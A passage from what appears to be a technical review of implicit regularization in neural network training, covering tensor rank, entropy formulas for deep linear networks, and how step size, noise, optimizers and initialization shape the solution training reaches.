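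When Razin and Cohen trained such tensor factorizations with small steps, starting near zero and without limiting the rank, the results tended to have low tensor rank, as with matrices. Milanesi, Kadri and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization*, found the same tendency in two other kinds of factorization, Tucker and tensor train, on both synthetic and real data.

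### How the components grow

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, explained this tendency with an equation for the size sᵣ of each outer product, or component. Gradient flow preserves the differences between the squared lengths of the vectors in a component. If those lengths start out equal, then

dsᵣ/dt = N · sᵣ^(2 − 2/N) · γᵣ,

where γᵣ is the rate at which the loss would fall if the component grew in its current direction. The equation has the same form as the one for singular values, but N now counts the inputs instead of the layers. A network with three inputs and one hidden layer therefore separates its components as sharply as three matrix factors separate singular values.

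This growth law does not guarantee low rank, because every γᵣ that stays positive for long enough can produce a large component. Unlike the singular directions of a matrix, tensor components need not be perpendicular, so large ones can nearly cancel. Some rank-3 tensors are limits of rank-2 tensors whose two components grow without bound. A model can approach a perfect fit to such a target at a lower rank than any exact fit has, as it can in the 2-by-2 matrix problem with one missing entry.

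Razin and colleagues proved more for the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Under technical conditions, training follows a path of rank-1 tensors for any chosen time or distance, provided it starts close enough to zero. If a rank-1 solution exists and all such paths converge to it uniformly, training from a vanishingly small start reaches it too. This corresponds to the first stage of greedy low-rank learning, but the theorem does not cover the later stages, in which the rank would rise.

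The team also asked whether tensor rank is a sensible measure of complexity for real data. They found that models of extremely low tensor rank could fit two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, whereas fitting random data required a far higher rank. This matters because a preference for low rank can help a network generalize only if low-rank functions fit real data.

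### Grouping the inputs in a tree

A network with one hidden layer multiplies all its inputs at once, whereas deep convolutional networks combine neighboring inputs first and then combine the results. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) extends the analysis to a model of this second kind, again with multiplication as the nonlinearity.

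The corresponding measure, hierarchical tensor rank, is a list of matrix ranks. A tree describes the order in which the network combines its inputs, and the list has one rank for each group of inputs in the tree. The matrix for a group is the tensor rearranged to have a row for every setting of the group and a column for every setting of the other inputs. A low rank means the group interacts with the other inputs only in simple ways.

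The result depends on the tree, so the same function can have different complexities under two architectures. One example is a function of four binary inputs that equals 1 if the first matches the second and the third matches the fourth, and 0 otherwise. If the tree pairs the first input with the second, the rank for that pair is 1, because the function is a product of one factor for each pair. If the tree pairs the first with the third, the rank for that pair is 4, the highest possible.

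*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) compares matrix, tensor and hierarchical tensor factorization. In all three, the relevant sizes changed slowly when small and quickly when large. These sizes were the singular values for matrices, the component norms for tensors, and the norms of local components within the tree for hierarchical tensors. The targets had rank 5 (for hierarchical tensors, rank 5 for every group in the tree), and training recovered them with errors of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.005, respectively. Because every target had low rank, the experiments show that the bias can help, but not that training always finds the lowest rank.

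### The weight matrices of ReLU networks

Tensor rank does not transfer directly to ordinary ReLU networks, which take continuous inputs and do not multiply them together. The rank of a weight matrix is always defined, but it can be uninformative. A single ReLU neuron has one row of weights, so the rank is 1 for every nonzero solution and cannot distinguish the endpoints (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.21) in Vardi and Shamir's three-example dataset.

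Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* that gradient flow on wider networks can fail to minimize rank, even approximately, for most datasets with two examples.

For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer must map the input (1, 0) to the output (1, 0), and the input (−0.6, 0.8) to the output (0, 1). A first weight matrix of rank 1 is enough, because the weights of one hidden neuron can point along (0.89, −0.45) and those of another in the opposite direction. The first neuron is then active only on the first input, and the second neuron only on the second input.

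On this dataset, training from tiny initial weights finds a solution with the smallest norm but not the lowest rank. A neuron that is active on only one input is pushed only along that input, so it becomes nearly parallel to it. Neurons that start out active on both inputs generally turn until they are inactive on one of them. The two inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, so a neuron parallel to one stays inactive on the other. The hidden neurons therefore end up along two different lines, and the matrix has rank 2. The sum of squared weights is 4, the minimum, compared with at least 4.47 for a rank-1 solution.

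### Learning a single neuron

Chistikov, Englert and Lazic (2023) found the opposite outcome in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*. They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width, learning from targets generated by a single "teacher" neuron. If the inputs point in directions sufficiently similar to the teacher's weights, gradient flow from a small initialization reaches zero loss, and the hidden weights approach rank 1, with the active neurons parallel to the teacher. They also showed that a different zero-loss network can have a smaller Euclidean norm.

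The two can differ, for example, when the teacher's weights are (0, 0, 1), the inputs are (0, 0.5, 1), (0.8, 0.55, 1) and (−0.8, 0.55, 1), and all three targets are 1. Copying the teacher takes one hidden neuron and a sum of squared weights of 2. A neuron with the shorter weight vector (0, 0.3, 0.85) outputs 1, 1.015 and 1.015. Two very small neurons, each active on only one of the last two inputs, can subtract the excess. Together, the three neurons have a sum of squared weights of about 1.88, but their weight matrix has rank 3.

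Training is unlikely to find this network because the small neurons would have to be inactive on some inputs to reach it. As long as every growing neuron is active on all inputs, the network being trained behaves like a two-layer linear network with one output. The matrix form of balancedness then keeps the hidden weights close to rank 1, and the only linear function that fits these three examples is the teacher.

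Even in this setting, low rank alone does not explain why training copies the teacher. Two neurons with weights (0, −40, 21) and (0, 40, −21) together compute the absolute value of −40x₂ + 21x₃, which is also 1 on all three inputs, and their weight matrix also has rank 1.

### Why depth can lower rank

Timor and colleagues also proved that sufficiently deep ReLU networks favor low rank in some settings. For classification, they considered the network with the smallest weights that still achieves a given margin. They measured the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and 1/√m for a matrix with m equal nonzero singular values.

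If no input is longer than 1 and every output must have a size of at least 1, the product of the layers' largest singular values must be at least 1, because a layer can stretch its input by at most its largest singular value. The Frobenius norms can still be small. If a shallower network achieves the margin, extra layers only have to pass its output z forward, which takes two neurons, max(0, z) and max(0, −z). Such a layer has a Frobenius norm of √2. The smallest-norm solution spreads its norm evenly over the layers, so in a very deep network each layer needs a Frobenius norm only slightly above √2.

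For example, suppose a three-layer network whose layers each have Frobenius norm 10 achieves the margin. By this argument, the average ratio in the smallest-norm network with 10 layers is at least 0.38, about the ratio of a matrix with seven equal nonzero singular values. With 100 layers it is at least 0.66, which corresponds to slightly more than two equal singular values.

Here a small norm leads to low rank, so the two explanations can both be true. But the theorem describes the smallest-norm network, while gradient flow is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point of the margin problem. The theorem therefore supports a bias towards low rank in deep networks only to the extent that training comes close to the optimum.

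### Entropy as a count of factorizations

Another proposal is based on how many settings of the weights compute the same function. *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network* (Menon and Yu, 2025) measures this for a linear network. Suppose N balanced square factors multiply to a matrix X with singular values σᵢ. Each factor then has the singular values σᵢ^(1/N). Inserting a rotation and its inverse between any two neighboring factors changes neither X nor the balance, so the balanced factorizations of X form a surface in the space of all weights.

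The Boltzmann entropy S(X) is the logarithm of the volume of this surface. The name comes from physics, where Boltzmann's formula counts the microscopic arrangements that produce the same observable state. For a matrix of full rank, Menon and Yu proved that

S(X) = constant + ½ Σ ln[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)/(σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))],

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. If two singular values are equal, one takes the limit.

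For a 2-by-2 matrix with two factors, the fraction simplifies to σ₁ + σ₂, so

S(X) = constant + ½ ln(σ₁ + σ₂).

As the inserted rotation makes a full turn, the two factors trace a circle whose radius is the Euclidean norm of all the weights. For balanced factors, that radius is √(2(σ₁ + σ₂)). Reflections add a second circle of the same size. The volume is the total length of the two circles, which is proportional to the square root of the nuclear norm, σ₁ + σ₂.

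This entropy is unrelated to the Shannon entropy used to define effective rank, which depends only on the proportions of the singular values. The table omits the constant from S(X).

| Matrix | Effective rank | S(X), two factors | S(X), three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| diag(1.4, 0.2) | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| diag(14, 2) | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.91 |

The first two matrices have the same Frobenius norm, but the one with equal singular values has higher entropy. Multiplying a matrix by 10 also raises its entropy. Preferring high entropy therefore means preferring larger matrices and, among matrices with the same Frobenius norm, those with more equal singular values.

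### Free energy

To turn entropy into an objective, Menon and Yu subtract it from the loss E(X), which gives the free energy

F(X) = E(X) − S(X)/β.

The parameter β is an inverse temperature, so a large β means weak noise. The noise in their model moves the weights only among factorizations of the same X, but X still changes over time, for the same reason that a point on a circle drifts outwards if it keeps taking small random steps along the tangent. Each step lands slightly outside the circle. On average, the noise pushes X towards higher entropy. For a 2-by-2 matrix with two factors, this push alone raises the nuclear norm at a constant rate of 1/β and keeps the ratio of the singular values fixed.

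Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, found the exact minimizers of the free energy for certain convex losses that depend only on the singular values. All the singular values are equal at these minimizers. For example, with the loss ½(σ₁² + σ₂²) and two factors, the minimum is at zero without noise, but noise moves both singular values to 1/(2√β), which is 0.05 for β = 100. The resulting matrix has full rank and the highest possible effective rank, so entropy raises the rank in this case.

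Menon and Yu conjecture that entropy explains which solution gradient descent reaches in problems such as matrix completion. They propose minimizing F for each β and then letting the noise go to zero. Chen and colleagues say entropy's role in matrix completion is still open, because the matrix completion loss depends on individual entries as well as on singular values.

A small matrix completion problem points to a difficulty with the conjecture. Menon (2024), in *The geometry of the deep linear network*, considers 2-by-2 matrices with rows (1, a) and (b, 1), with a and b missing. In the experiments he describes, training from random starts moved towards rank-1 solutions and clustered around the matrix of all ones. With two factors, the entropy of a solution increases with its nuclear norm, which grows without limit as a does. The free energy therefore has no minimum for any β, however weak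 the noise. It has no isolated local minimum either, because the loss does not depend on a or b and the nuclear norm is convex.

The matrix of all ones has a nuclear norm of 2, the smallest of any solution, so its entropy is also the lowest. With three factors, its entropy is lower than that of the identity matrix, which fits the data equally well. So maximizing entropy in this problem would favor solutions unlike those that training found. The conjecture would need at least a limit on the size of the matrices or some other change to apply here.

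Entropy also does not describe noiseless training. Under gradient flow from a balanced start, the path of X depends only on the loss and the geometry of the factorization. With weak noise, the entropy term acts so slowly that it has little effect over a fixed training time, though it could matter during a long run after the loss has become almost flat. Menon suggests that the noise in the model loosely corresponds to rounding errors in a computer. He stresses that the model does not represent stochastic gradient descent, whose noise comes from random subsets of the data.

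### Comparing the measures

An explicit regularizer has to be defined for the model, and a theorem should connect it to training. To be useful, it should also predict which solution training reaches.

| Measure | Where it is defined | What researchers have proved | Does it predict the endpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor rank | Networks that multiply discrete inputs | A growth law, and rank-1 paths under special conditions | Only in special rank-1 cases |
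| Hierarchical tensor rank | Deep versions of these networks | A similar growth law within the tree | Not in general |
| Rank of weight matrices | Any network with weight matrices | Rank 1 when learning a neuron from suitable inputs, but failures on most two-example datasets | No, since several rank-1 networks can fit |
| Boltzmann entropy | Balanced linear networks | An exact formula, and minimizers for some losses that depend only on singular values | Not in the 2-by-2 completion problem |

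Tensor rank is the strongest candidate for extending the matrix results, because it has both a nonlinear model and a matching growth law. But the law describes how components grow during training, and the theorem about the endpoint needs further assumptions about where the training paths lead. Many solutions can also share the lowest tensor rank, as they can with matrices.

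## How do the path, the step size and the noise change the solution?

Most of the results so far assume gradient flow on the whole dataset. Real training takes finite steps and usually computes each one from a small random batch of examples. In linear regression started from zero, these differences don't change the endpoint as long as training converges, because every update is still a linear combination of the inputs.

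This protection does not apply when the model is not linear in its parameters. The gradient then depends on both the current weights and the inputs, so two runs that receive the same total push can end at different solutions. In the diagonal linear network, one can calculate how far apart those solutions are.

### Finite steps in the diagonal network

In this network wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every weight starts at α. Gradient flow keeps the product uᵢvᵢ at α² and ends at the solution with the lowest value of the potential Q, whose shape depends on α. Now let gradient descent take a step of size η when the slope of the loss in wᵢ is gᵢ. It multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so

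uᵢvᵢ ← uᵢvᵢ(1 − 4η²gᵢ²).

Unless the step is very large, the product shrinks each time. Over a whole run, this replaces α with an effective starting scale aᵢ for each coefficient, given by

aᵢ² = α² · Πₖ |1 − 4η²gᵢ(k)²|,

where gᵢ(k) is the slope at step k. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that if a run converges to a zero-loss solution, that solution still minimizes a potential of the same form as Q, with the aᵢ in place of α and a small shift in the starting point. The theorem covers any sequence of step sizes and any batch size.

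The table applies this to the earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, with α = 0.1 and the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)².

| Step size | a₁ | a₂ | Solution reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.100 | 0.100 | (0.155, 2.422) |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.078 | (0.172, 2.414) |
| 0.04 | 0.071 | 0.015 | (0.221, 2.390) |

Larger steps here move the solution away from the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, (0, 2.5), whereas a smaller α brings gradient flow closer to it. The slope in w₂ is always twice the slope in w₁, so a₂ shrinks more than a₁, and a smaller scale means a heavier penalty on the corresponding coefficient.

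Even and colleagues argue that one can roughly ignore the shift in the starting point. This works at a step size of 0.01, where the effective scales alone predict (0.18, 2.41). At 0.04 they predict (0.50, 2.25), which is far from the actual solution, so the shift matters when the step size is close to the largest that allows convergence.

Finite steps also produce a tie of the kind described earlier. The input (2, 4) with output 10 has the same zero-loss solutions as the original example, the input (1, 2) with output 5, but its gradients are four times as large. With a step size of 0.01, training therefore ends at (0.221, 2.390) on the scaled example and at (0.172, 2.414) on the original. A fixed R that both runs minimize must have the same value at these two points. This excludes Q for every α, because Q has only one minimum on the line of solutions. Gradient flow ends at the same point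 on both datasets.

### Sampling noise

Computing each step from a random example adds noise. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a continuous-time model of this process. They proved that, with small enough steps, it converges with high probability to the zero-loss solution that minimizes Q with the effective scales

aᵢ = α · exp(−2γsᵢ ∫L dt).

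Here γ is the step size, sᵢ is the mean square of the i-th input over the training examples, and L is a quarter of the mean squared error. The integral adds up the loss over the whole run, with each step counting as γ units of time. If γ = 0.05, sᵢ = 1 and the integral is 10, the exponent is −1, and a starting scale of 0.1 acts like 0.037. If training were slower and the integral were 20, the same starting scale would act like 0.014. Slower convergence therefore strengthens the preference for few nonzero coefficients.

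The potential keeps its form because the noise in each step is a combination of the inputs, weighted by the current parameters. Random noise of equal strength in every direction would destroy this structure.

Pesme and colleagues tested the formula on a problem with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero. Two runs of stochastic gradient descent from the same start, differing only in the random choice of examples, had different loss integrals and reached different solutions. The run with the larger loss integral predicted better. In another test, they calculated the effective scales from a completed stochastic run and started full-batch gradient descent from them. It converged to nearly the same solution as the stochastic run.

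Noise and large steps can also work together. In an experiment by Even and colleagues with 20 examples and 30 coefficients, three of them nonzero, larger steps improved the predictions of stochastic gradient descent but worsened those of full-batch gradient descent. With random Gaussian inputs, the full-batch slopes at the start are largest for the coefficients that should end up nonzero, so their scales shrink most and the penalty wrongly falls most heavily on them. A single random example gives slopes of similar average size for every coefficient, so the scales shrink almost evenly and the penalty approaches the plain ℓ1 norm. This explanation assumes that the first few steps largely determine the pattern, which the team observed in simulations but did not prove.

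### A regularizer known only after training

An explicit function therefore describes the endpoint in both cases, but its formula contains slopes or losses from the training run, so one has to train the model first to know them. Pesme and colleagues acknowledge that their minimization problem "only makes sense a posteriori".

Even and colleagues contrast their result with a trivial description, such as minimizing the distance to the solution that training reached. The contrast is fair, but the form of the potential alone provides little information. In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, suitable values of a₁ and a₂ can make any solution with two positive coefficients the minimizer. The formula for the scales is the useful part because it shows how they respond to choices made before training. For Gaussian inputs, for instance, Even and colleagues showed that the total shrinkage, measured by summing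 ln(α²/aᵢ²) over the coefficients, is on average proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. We can therefore predict that halving the batch size will move the solution further from that of gradient flow, but not exactly where it will end.

### When large steps rule out a solution

Large steps also limit which solutions gradient descent can settle at. The sharpness of a solution is the largest curvature of the loss there. If it exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, small displacements grow with each step, so gradient descent leaves the solution even though its loss is zero.

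For a single training example, the sharpness of a zero-loss solution of the diagonal network is

4Σxᵢ²(uᵢ² + vᵢ²),

which is at least 4Σxᵢ²|wᵢ|. In the example, the sharpness at (0, 2.5) is at least 4 × 4 × 2.5 = 40, so gradient descent with a step size above 0.05 cannot settle there. With a step size of 0.07, it can settle only where w₂ is below about 1.07, which makes the ℓ1 norm at least 3.93.

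The same limit can force training out of the kernel regime. With α = 10, the sharpness at the starting weights is 4,000, so with any step size above 0.0005 gradient descent must first move to much smaller weights. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (Nacson et al., 2022) uses this kind of argument for inputs with nonzero mean. It proves that stable solutions have a bounded weighted ℓ1 norm, even when gradient flow would have stayed in the kernel regime. This bound restricts where training can end but, unlike the effective-scale formula, does not identify the endpoint.

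This limit applies to nonlinear networks too. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, by Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, showed that larger steps make the function learned by a ReLU network with one hidden layer smoother, whatever the initialization. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) trained networks to classify images and found that the sharpness and the ℓ1 norm of the final weights hardly changed with step size below a critical value, set by the greatest sharpness along the gradient flow path. Above that value, sharpness fell roughly as 2/η, where η is the step size, while the norm rose. In some of the experiments, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size, where neither quantity was at its minimum. Preferences for small norms and low sharpness can therefore conflict, as in the two-coefficient example.

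### Drift after the data are fitted

Sampling noise shrinks to zero as the model fits its data, because the gradient on every example also goes to zero. Label noise, a fresh random error added to the target at each step, persists. In linear regression, it only makes the weights jitter around the least-norm solution, because it cannot move them out of the span of the inputs. In the diagonal network, it makes the weights drift along the set of zero-loss solutions.

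Suppose that the target alternates at random between 5 + δ and 5 − δ after the model has fitted the output 5. A step toward the higher target multiplies uᵢ by 1 + 2ηδxᵢ, and a step toward the lower one multiplies it by 1 − 2ηδxᵢ. Together they multiply uᵢ by 1 − 4η²δ²xᵢ². With η = 0.01 and δ = 1, each such pair of steps shrinks u₁ by 0.04% and u₂ by 0.16%.

The model now predicts slightly too little on average, so the gradient pushes the weights back up. This correction raises ln u₂ twice as fast as ln u₁, because the second input is twice as large. When the solution is close to (0, 2.5), the correction restores the 0.16% that u₂ lost and raises u₁ by 0.08%. Since u₁ had lost only 0.04%, its net gain is 0.04%. While w₁ is small, it therefore doubles about every 1,700 steps, and w₂ falls slowly, which maintains the fit.

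The drift ends at (5, 0). This solution has twice the ℓ1 norm of (0, 2.5), but the lowest sharpness of any solution, 20 compared with 40 at (0, 2.5). The weights would stay at (0, 2.5) only if they started there with u₁ exactly zero, because multiplicative updates leave a zero weight at zero.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) described this drift for a general class of models in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. The noise rapidly shakes the parameters in directions that change the predictions. Because the loss surface bends, these shakes do not average out, and they slowly and steadily move the parameters along the zero-loss set. Under label noise, this motion lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The motion becomes noticeable after about 1/η² steps, so halving the step size η means about four times as many steps.

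For the diagonal network, minimizing the trace means minimizing Σsᵢ|wᵢ|, where sᵢ is again the mean square of the i-th input. If the inputs all have similar sizes, this is close to the ordinary ℓ1 norm, and label noise leads to solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Li, Wang and Arora proved that, on suitable random data, label noise does this even from a large initialization, and with far fewer examples than gradient descent needs in the kernel regime. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) reports a related result for a continuous-time version of such a model, where label noise leads to the solution of a Lasso problem, which is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty.

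Unlike the effective scales, the function Σsᵢ|wᵢ| can be written down before training, because it depends only on the inputs. But it describes the solution at the end of the drift, not when the model first fits the data. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that label-noise training with very small steps first follows gradient flow to zero loss. If training stops soon after that, gradient flow's implicit regularization describes the result better. In the example, the same run would give about (0.16, 2.42) if stopped early and (5, 0) if continued long enough.

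### One-way drops in rank

In matrix factorization, noise can make the solution change suddenly rather than drift. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, studied linear networks with three or more layers and an explicit penalty on the squared weights. The penalty keeps the model from fitting its data perfectly, so sampling noise never disappears. The penalized loss also has local minima of different ranks, and full-batch gradient descent can get stuck at one with a higher rank than needed to fit the data.

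They proved that stochastic gradient descent, with a small enough penalty and step size, always eventually moves to a region of lower rank and has zero probability of returning. The rank can drop when a long run of samples happens to come from only a few columns of the matrix. During that run, the penalty shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero.

The drop is permanent because of the growth law for singular values. With N layers, fitting the data makes a small singular value σ grow at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N), while the penalty shrinks it at a rate proportional to σ. For N ≥ 3 the exponent is above 1, so the shrinkage is faster than the growth once σ is small enough. With two layers both rates are proportional to σ, so a small singular value can grow back if the data gradient is large enough.

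Wang and Jacot tested this on a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (0.25, 1), whose only rank-1 completion has 4 as the missing entry. They trained a three-layer network with a strong penalty and large steps, and at various points branched off separate runs with a weak penalty and small steps. The rank of the main run dropped to 1 at about step 2,000. Only the runs that branched off after the drop filled in the missing entry correctly.

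A search for the lowest penalty cannot explain the drop. For three layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of σ^(2/3), which is about 2.62 for the rank-1 completion and 1.98 for the best rank-2 completion. A weak penalty therefore favors rank 2, but the noise led to rank 1. The drop also contradicts a common approximation that treats the noise as random and equally strong in all directions. Under that approximation, training could jump back to a higher rank and would spend more time at minima with lower loss.

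The theorem does not show that drops are common in practice. It assumes that each sample is drawn independently, whereas practitioners usually shuffle the data and use every example once per pass, which limits how long an unbalanced run of samples can last. Wang and Jacot warn that the waiting time can be "absurdly large". When they changed the 0.25 to 0.1, none of five three-layer networks dropped to rank 1 within 5,000 steps, though all five four-layer networks did. The rank of the result also depends on when training stops, because if training continues indefinitely, the rank eventually falls to 1 or below even when fitting the data requires a higher rank.

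### Small batches and Muon

For some optimizers, noise changes even the order in which a network learns. Under gradient flow from a small start, large singular values of the target appear before small ones. Muon removes this order when it uses the full dataset, because it sets all the nonzero singular values of each gradient to 1. In a two-layer linear network with suitably aligned weights, each singular value θ of the product then follows

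dθ/dt = √θ · sign(λ − θ),

where λ is its target. From a start near zero, every θ grows as t²/4 until it reaches its target. A target of 1 is reached at time 2 and a target of 4 only at time 4, so the weaker feature is finished first.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, reported that noise from small batches restores the usual order. Taking the sign of a number discards its size, but adding noise first preserves some of that information on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, for example, a signal of 1 gives an average sign of about 0.08 and a signal of 2 gives about 0.16. When noise dominates, Muon's average update is therefore nearly proportional to the gradient. With time rescaled, the equation becomes

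dθ/dt = √θ · (λ − θ).

By the time the singular value with target 4 is half learned, the one with target 1 has reached only about 0.17. This separation is weaker than under gradient flow, but it increases with depth. The calculation assumes noise of equal size in every direction, and Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that this may be why it predicts shorter delays than they saw in simulations with real batches.

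Even with noise, Muon is not equivalent to gradient descent. Its counterpart for diagonal networks is sign descent. For a diagonal network with L layers, started near zero with balanced weights, Jacobs and Burkholz proved that the averaged dynamics of noisy sign descent minimize Σ|wᵢ|^(1 + 1/L). With w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 and two layers, this gives about (0.56, 2.22), between the Euclidean solution (1, 2) and the ℓ1 solution (0, 2.5). These dynamics approach the ℓ1 solution only in very deep networks, whereas gradient flow approaches it at any depth of two or more. In an experiment with 20 layers, full-batch sign descent fitted the data with many nonzero coefficients. With small batches, or with noise added to the full-batch gradient, it recovered the five correct ones.

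The evidence from larger models is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image classifier, DeiT-small, with Muon and found that smaller batches gave weight matrices of lower effective rank. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size also raised the total effective rank, but only by about 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and 0.3% when they scaled the learning rate with the batch. The amount of text was fixed, so larger batches also meant fewer updates, and noise may not explain the whole difference.

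Batch size can also reverse the effect of an optimizer's settings. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and a parameter called β₂ sets how much weight older gradients keep in the average of the squares. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) reports that raising β₂ pushes training towards sharper regions when batches are large, but can counteract that push when they are small. The analysis is a small-step approximation, and the paper's language-model experiments agreed with the direction it predicted.

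## How much does the training path matter in practical networks?

In the diagonal network, one can calculate how step size and noise change the solution. No such formula exists for image classifiers or language models, so researchers train the same network repeatedly and compare the results. These experiments measure path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model to the details and order of training, beyond what the set of zero-loss solutions determines. They measure it in three ways:

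- Variation between random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, usually both the starting weights and the order of the data.
- Sensitivity to early changes, meaning how far apart two runs end if they differ only by a small change near the start.
- Persistence of the initialization, meaning how much a property of the starting weights, such as their overall size, still affects the trained model.

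These need not go together. A tiny push can send a ball on a mountain ridge into either valley, but the ball's final position may not show how high the ridge was.

### Same test score, different model

Test accuracy can hide path dependence. In the earlier example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, suppose every test input is a multiple of the training input (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) then give the same correct answer on every test input, but on the input (1, 0) they give 5 and 1. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and lack the same kinds of inputs, so test accuracy doesn't measure what the models do on those inputs.

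Models with equal accuracy can also disagree on the test data. If two classifiers each label 80% of the test examples correctly but share no mistakes, they disagree on 40% of the examples. Detecting path dependence therefore requires comparing individual predictions, weights, or behavior on other kinds of data.

### One altered weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. At some point in training they copied the network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions on the same sequence of batches. They measured the loss barrier, how far the training loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A barrier near zero suggests that both runs ended in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

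Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same change had much less effect. Halfway through, it took a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

Two networks that compute the same function can still have a barrier between them if their hidden neurons are ordered differently. Kwok and colleagues searched for reorderings that would align the two networks, but the ones they found did not lower the barriers. The networks' internal representations of the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher. The early change therefore seems to have led to a different function.

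Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an already trained network on new data, was far less sensitive. Longer pretraining made it even more stable for image models, but not always for language models. On two of the tasks, BERT, a language model from 2018, was least stable when fine-tuning started from its final checkpoint, after two million steps of pretraining. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a more recent model, when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on math problems.

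### How long does a network remember its initialization?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied how long the size of the starting weights matters. They multiplied the random starting weights by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a standard choice. They defined initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest test accuracy across these scales, after averaging over seeds.

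In their main experiment, they trained 6,250 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, covering 25 scales, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds. Each network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with a low initial learning rate (step size) of 0.001. With batches of 128, plain SGD reached over 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest scale to just under 59% at the largest, a memory of 26.5 percentage points. The memory was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon. With batches of 16, the memory was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam.

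Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs left the result's dependence on initialization essentially unchanged, though this test used only one seed. Better settings removed that dependence. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, data augmentation and batches of 128, SGD reached 94.2% test accuracy at both the smallest and largest initialization scales. So SGD's result does not always depend on its initialization, and the full set of training settings matters more than the choice of optimizer.

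The paper does not define a single forgetting time in epochs. It proposes three "clocks", each of which adds up one influence over all the training steps:

- for the noise and finite steps of SGD, (1/b)Ση²
- for weight decay, λΣη
- for Adam-type methods, Ση

Here b is the batch size, η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

A network with two weights, which computes uvx, shows where the powers of η come from. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, as in the balancedness law. If g is the slope of the loss in the product uv, a finite gradient step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu, so

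u² − v² ← (u² − v²)(1 − η²g²).

The difference therefore shrinks only in proportion to η², where η is the learning rate. Adam's rescaling moves both weights by roughly η, so the difference can change in proportion to η, which is a thousand times larger than η² when the learning rate is 0.001.

We can compare the SGD clock with the measured memory of plain SGD after 300 epochs. The clock values in the table don't account for the gradual decrease in the learning rate.

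| Learning rate | Batch size | SGD clock | Memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 470 | 4.5 |

Memory falls almost steadily as the clock advances. With the settings in the first row, the clock would take about 1.9 million epochs to reach 4.7, which explains why 5,000 epochs made so little difference. The clocks do not share a unit, however. At a value of 4.7, less than 1 point of memory remained on the weight decay clock, compared with 9.7 points on the SGD clock. Das and colleagues present the formulas as a way to organize the results, because they proved the formulas only for linear networks.

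The poor accuracy at large scales may also result partly from tiny early SGD steps, rather than from a lasting preference for the function the network started with. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by c leaves its output unchanged but divides the gradient by c, so an SGD step rotates the weights c² times less. At a scale of 2.5, the early steps are in effect 625 times smaller than at 0.1.

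A training recipe can erase the effect of the initial scale and still leave the choice of basin to chance. Adam, weight decay, smaller batches and higher learning rates all reduced initialization memory. But Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay made networks more sensitive to small early changes, while larger batches and a slower rise in the learning rate made them less sensitive.

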